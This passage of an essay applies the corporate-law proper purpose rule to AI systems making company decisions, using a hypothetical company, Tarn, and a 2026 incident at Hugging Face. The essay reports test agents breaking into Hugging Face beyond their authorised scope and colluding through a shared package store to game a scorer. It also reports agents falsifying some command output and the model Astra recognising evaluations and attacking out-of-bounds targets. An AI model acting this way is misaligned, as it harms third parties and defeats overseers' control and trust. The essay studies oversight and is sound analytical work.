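The tester could instead change the records so that Ms Reed supports the resolutions, but this may also remove a proper reason for restricting her shares. Hidden alliances between shareholders matter most before a contested vote, so even a system concerned only with disclosure might be quicker to restrict her shares then. Part of the drop from 92 to 31 could therefore be innocent. In *Mills v Mills*, Mr Justice Dixon similarly thought that a director's impending loss of votes could explain the timing of a decision without being an improper reason for it.

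Telling the system to ignore votes has a different problem, because the added instruction may itself change the system's behaviour. That effect can be large. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs where the rules did not specify whether the internet was out of bounds, but in only 2 of 500 where they excluded it more explicitly. By Tian and Pearl's formula, at least 97% of the attacks in the first set of runs depended on the gap in the rules. The figures show that a clear prohibition works well, but not what Astra was pursuing when it attacked.

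None of these methods is reliable alone. Ms Reed has a much better case if the restriction rate falls by a similar amount under two or three of them than if it falls under only one.

### Tests that the system recognises

A system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning how well its aims match those its developers intended.

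If Tarn's system detected that it was being tested for vote manipulation, it might treat Ms Reed properly in both copies, and the test would show no effect from the vote. A test that finds no difference is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds a large difference. But detection could also create a false difference if the edited copy looked more artificial than the original.

Using real records reduces the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding tool, kept each conversation fixed up to the final turn, and had Astra write a new one. Another model compared the two versions and picked Astra's as the original 42.6% of the time; perfect imitation would give 50%. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

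The same exercise shows why the model version matters. On identical tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra. If Tarn's supplier had replaced the model since the restriction, testing the new one would reveal little about why the old one chose Ms Reed. Tian and Pearl similarly note that their limits can guide policy only if background conditions stay constant. Tarn would have to preserve the old version, or have a contract that required its supplier to do so.

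### Which purpose was the main one

Repeated runs can show that a consideration made a difference without showing that it was the main purpose. Suppose the tester also corrects the error in Ms Reed's reply, and gets these results:

| | Vote at stake | No vote at stake |
|---|---|---|
| **Error in her reply** | 92 of 100 restricted | 31 of 100 restricted |
| **Correct reply** | 3 of 100 restricted | 0 of 100 restricted |

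Correcting the error prevents more restrictions than removing the vote does, but this is weak support for any argument by Tarn that enforcing disclosure was the system's main purpose. Tarn's articles allow a restriction only when a reply is false or missing, so restrictions should almost vanish when the reply is correct, even if the system's only purpose is to win the vote. JKX's article had a similar condition, and most of the directors still acted mainly to pass the resolutions. The error may have given the system an opportunity to use the power without being its reason for using it.

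The opposite mistake is possible with 92 and 88 restrictions. The vote made little or no difference, so on the modest definition it was hardly a purpose, yet the chain of thought might discuss almost nothing else. Lord Sumption thought that the purpose directors felt most strongly about would ordinarily also be the one that caused their decision, but he accepted that the two could differ. A court applying the substantial-purpose test would have to go back to what the system wrote, which might not faithfully reflect how it reached its decision.

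It could also ask why the system had spared other shareholders who made the same error.

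## What the rule would catch and miss in an AI-run company

Ms Reed complained about a single restriction. A company that relies on an AI system for a year also has to worry about drift. An organisation drifts when its decisions come to serve aims that the people who gave it its powers did not authorise. Judges developed the purpose rule to settle disputes about particular decisions, so detecting drift with it requires applying it to many decisions and comparing the results.

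### A year at Tarn

Tarn is still a public company with 1,000 shares, of which Ms Reed owns 510. Its board uses an AI system to restrict the shares of people who fail to answer disclosure notices properly, to fix the dates of general meetings, and to propose share issues. The directors approve or reject each proposed issue. The power to restrict shares exists to deal with missing information, as in *Eclairs*. The power to fix dates exists so that shareholders can meet and decide the company's business, and the power to issue shares exists to obtain what the business needs.

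The example assumes two points that a real claimant would have to establish. The first is that the court would treat the considerations that changed the system's decisions as the purposes for which Tarn used its powers. The second is that repeated runs have shown what those considerations were.

| Month | Decision | What the decision depended on | Under the purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Restricts the shares of an offshore company that ignored a disclosure notice | The missing answer | Proper |
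| March | Restricts Ms Reed's shares for an error it overlooks in other replies | Her votes would defeat a resolution | Improper |
| April | Postpones the annual meeting to a day when Ms Reed is abroad | The auditors need two more weeks | Proper |
| June | Ms Reed calls a meeting to appoint a new director; the system picks a day when she will be in hospital | The date makes her resolution less likely to pass | Improper |
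| July | Proposes 10 new shares, for cash, to pay for an oven | The oven | Proper |
| September | Picks the date with the lowest expected attendance | Small meetings are short and cheap | Unclear |
| October | Proposes 10 more shares, for cash, to pay for a van | The van | Proper |
| December | Proposes 40 shares for a flour supplier | The supplier will hold the shares for years and rarely votes against boards | Unclear |

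The April and June dates both keep Ms Reed away, but only the June date was chosen for that reason, as the meeting date was in *Cannon v Trask*. She might still win in June by appointing a proxy to vote on her behalf, but the purpose would be improper even if she did.

The September date is a harder case. A company may reasonably consider cost when it fixes a date, but the system cuts the cost by keeping shareholders away. Unlike the date in *Cannon v Trask*, this one keeps out the board's supporters and opponents alike. One judge might say that reducing attendance is never a proper use of the power to call meetings, while another might see a routine administrative choice.

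Whether the December proposal is proper depends on what "stable" ownership is for. Investors who stay for years may make it easier for Tarn to borrow, which is a business reason, or they may just protect the directors. A court that looked only at the directors' purposes would uphold the share issue if they approved it for a good reason of their own, such as a discount on flour.

### What the rule adds

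A reviewer who asked whether Tarn's system still "serves the company" could defend nearly everything in the table. Even the March restriction might have helped Tarn if the resolution was sensible. The purpose rule gives the reviewer a separate baseline for each power, and so lets them ask questions that evidence can answer, such as whether the system would have restricted these shares if their owner had supported the board, or whether it would have picked the same day if the resolution had been the board's own.

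Repeating the same questions can reveal a trend. Reviewers at a much larger company could rerun 100 restrictions from the start of the year and 100 from the end, with the voting records removed. If the system no longer imposes two of the early restrictions and 15 of the later ones, votes have come to matter more in its decisions. If it drops 15 from each group, it has been misusing the power all along, which is serious but isn't drift within the year.

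The reviewer also does not have to prove dishonesty or loss. This helps with an AI system because nobody has to decide whether it can be dishonest. The March restriction would be improper even if the resolution had failed anyway and Ms Reed had lost nothing.

The rule also draws attention to decisions that take control away from shareholders. Lord Sumption said in the UK Supreme Court that a battle for control was probably where the rule had "the most valuable part to play". Such decisions deserve extra scrutiny when software makes them. Shareholders can normally respond to the system's mistakes, such as buying the wrong oven, by replacing the directors, who can replace the system, but this becomes harder if the system has weakened the shareholders' votes.

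### Vague purposes

The December proposal is difficult mainly because the purpose of the power to issue shares is so broad. Tarn's board could reduce the problem by stating purposes when it hands the work to the system:

- **Restrictions:** to obtain missing information and protect other shareholders from its absence, whatever the effect on a vote.
- **Meeting dates:** to let as many shareholders as practicable attend, at a reasonable cost.
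- **Share issues:** to obtain money or assets on the best terms available, ignoring how an investor is likely to vote.

These statements settle the September and December decisions. A tester can also use them to choose what to change when rerunning a decision. For example, the tester can replace the flour supplier with an otherwise identical one that often votes against boards. This kind of test isn't possible with "strengthening the business", because nobody can remove that from a decision and run it again.

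A purpose stated too narrowly can stop the system doing something useful, such as restricting a shareholder who will clearly never answer. The board cannot give the system wider purposes than the board itself has. If the articles do not let the directors issue shares to keep themselves in office, they cannot authorise the system to issue shares for that purpose.

### Many proper decisions

Ms Reed held 51% of Tarn in June. The July share issue reduced her holding to 50.5% and the October issue reduced it to exactly 50%, so she can no longer pass an ordinary resolution alone. Tarn did get the oven and the van it needed.

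Perhaps the system proposed shares rather than loans both times because the directors had approved such proposals more readily in the past. Neither the system's choice nor the directors' approval depended on Ms Reed's votes. A court that considered the two share issues together would still find no improper purpose, so small decisions can shift control without breaching the purpose rule. It would be different if the system preferred shares to loans only when the new shares diluted her, and a reviewer should test for that pattern across the whole year.

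A limit on scope works better here. The board could require the system to refer to the shareholders any proposed share issue that, combined with others in the past year, would reduce someone's holding to 50% or to 25%. The October proposal would have triggered this requirement. If the system bypassed the requirement, a court could count shares to establish an excess of power, without asking about purposes.

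### Mistakes, and shareholders who change their minds

The purpose rule would miss an incompetent decision made for a proper purpose. If the system had misread Tarn's accounts and priced the October shares at half their value, the purpose would still have been to buy a van. Ms Reed would have to rely on another duty, such as the directors' duty to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. Section 179 of the Companies Act 2006 generally allows more than one duty to apply to the same case.

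Incompetence can look like misuse. A system that misreads foreign dates might restrict overseas shareholders because it wrongly treats their replies as late, and those shareholders might happen to oppose the board. If a tester changes the records to make them supporters and the system still restricts them, the fault is probably in how it reads dates. Restricting shareholders who had answered on time would still be an excess of power.

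The rule works less well when shareholders change their own aims. Ms Reed, the company's largest shareholder, may decide that she wants dividends and no more bakeries, while the system keeps proposing share issues to pay for expansion. This would not breach the rule, because the system is still acting for the purposes it was given.

The best reply is that shareholders can change their instructions formally. According to the official notes on *Companies Act 2006, Section 171*, the constitution that directors must follow includes both the articles and decisions taken in accordance with them. But Ms Reed never had enough votes to change the articles. With 51% she could have replaced the directors, and the new directors could have given the system new instructions within the existing purposes.

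The reverse case is more troubling. A system might read the shareholders' emails, conclude that most now want dividends, and start acting on that without a resolution. Many shareholders would be pleased, but it would still be drift because nobody with authority had approved the change.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had no director's powers under a company's articles, and Hugging Face was not a shareholder complaining about lost votes. But OpenAI had given the agents access to computers for a purpose, so one can still ask whether they exceeded that access, abused it or did both.

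Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did and wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's designers accidentally included targets that cannot be broken into that way, which they estimate make up 30–40% of the total. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing mark.

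The agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined the attack. They apparently wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make it accept results they had not properly earned. They thought the scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by the wrong route, but OpenAI had not switched on such a check.

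The attack itself was an excess of power. The instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified weakness against its target. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The attack would have been outside those instructions whatever the agents' purpose, even if they had meant to report a security flaw.

The messages are closer to an abuse of power. Agents needed only the ordinary permission to install software packages, and they used it to organise cheating. The comparison is imperfect, because a company's articles set out what directors are allowed to do, and a computer permission only determines what is technically possible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. If it had told them so, the messages would also have exceeded their powers.

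The case therefore seems to involve both improper purpose and excess of power, although excess accounts for the worst of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which covers both. A check on purpose would have added little once the agents were inside Hugging Face. It could have helped earlier, because the messages began on 8 July, three days before the main attack began on 11 July.

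The agents' exact motives are harder to establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the early account that they broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues later had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work. The investigators did not have time to check these results carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

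A court applying the substantial-purpose test would not need to separate the two purposes, because OpenAI had not given the agents access for either. Clear limits on scope are a considerable advantage here, because a court can find that the agents exceeded them without deciding which purpose they acted for.

The investigators also found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people, rather than the scorer and automated security checks. A test that required dishonesty towards OpenAI's staff would have been hard to meet on this evidence.

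### The cost of waiting for a complaint

Courts normally apply the purpose rule after a decision, when somebody complains. Ms Reed will notice if Tarn suspends her votes, but a shareholder with three shares who missed the September meeting will probably never learn why it was held that day, and would be unlikely to pay for a lawsuit if he did.

A complainant also needs records, and the Hugging Face investigation shows how much work it can take to review them. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI processing. Most of the roughly 1,300 records of individual agents' work were so long that AI models had to do much of the reading, and those models made mistakes. Many records had small gaps. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified the output of some of their own commands, though the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

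OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators praise its openness and say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, has. Ms Reed would have a similar problem if Tarn chose which of the system's records she could see, although a court can order a company to disclose documents.

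JKX's shareholders waited two and a half years for the final answer about a single board decision, while Tarn's system could restrict somebody's shares every day. Lord Sumption thought that judges could speed up a case even more drastically than in *Eclairs* if a takeover timetable required it.

### Records and regular reviews

Tarn can lower these costs by having the system log its reasons and by saving everything else a tester would need to repeat a decision. Tarn should store the logs where the system cannot alter them. The agents at OpenAI could edit some of the logs they had access to, but the investigators did not see them change the real records.

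The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Tarn would need to log ordinary decisions too, because the March restriction looked like a routine response to a false reply rather than an incident.

Reviewers cannot rerun everything, so they might take a random sample. If one restriction in 20 is improper, a sample of 10 has only a 40% chance of including at least one improper restriction, while a sample of 45 has a 90% chance. Reviewers would still have to recognise it as improper. Decisions that could change the result of a vote are rarer and more dangerous, so Tarn could have someone review all of them before they take effect.

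A review is of little use if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to Wijk and colleagues, heavy use by agents had crashed the shared package store on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the weakness that had given agents control of the store, and replaced the store with a fresh copy. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were leaving messages again. They still had a reason to communicate and some means of doing so after the repair.

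Tarn's directors are best placed to act on a review, but the system's improper decisions in March and June both helped them, so they may be slow to respond to a reviewer who reports only to the board. Tarn's shareholders would do better to choose the reviewer themselves and let the reviewer suspend a restriction, or move a meeting, until someone independent has looked at the decision.
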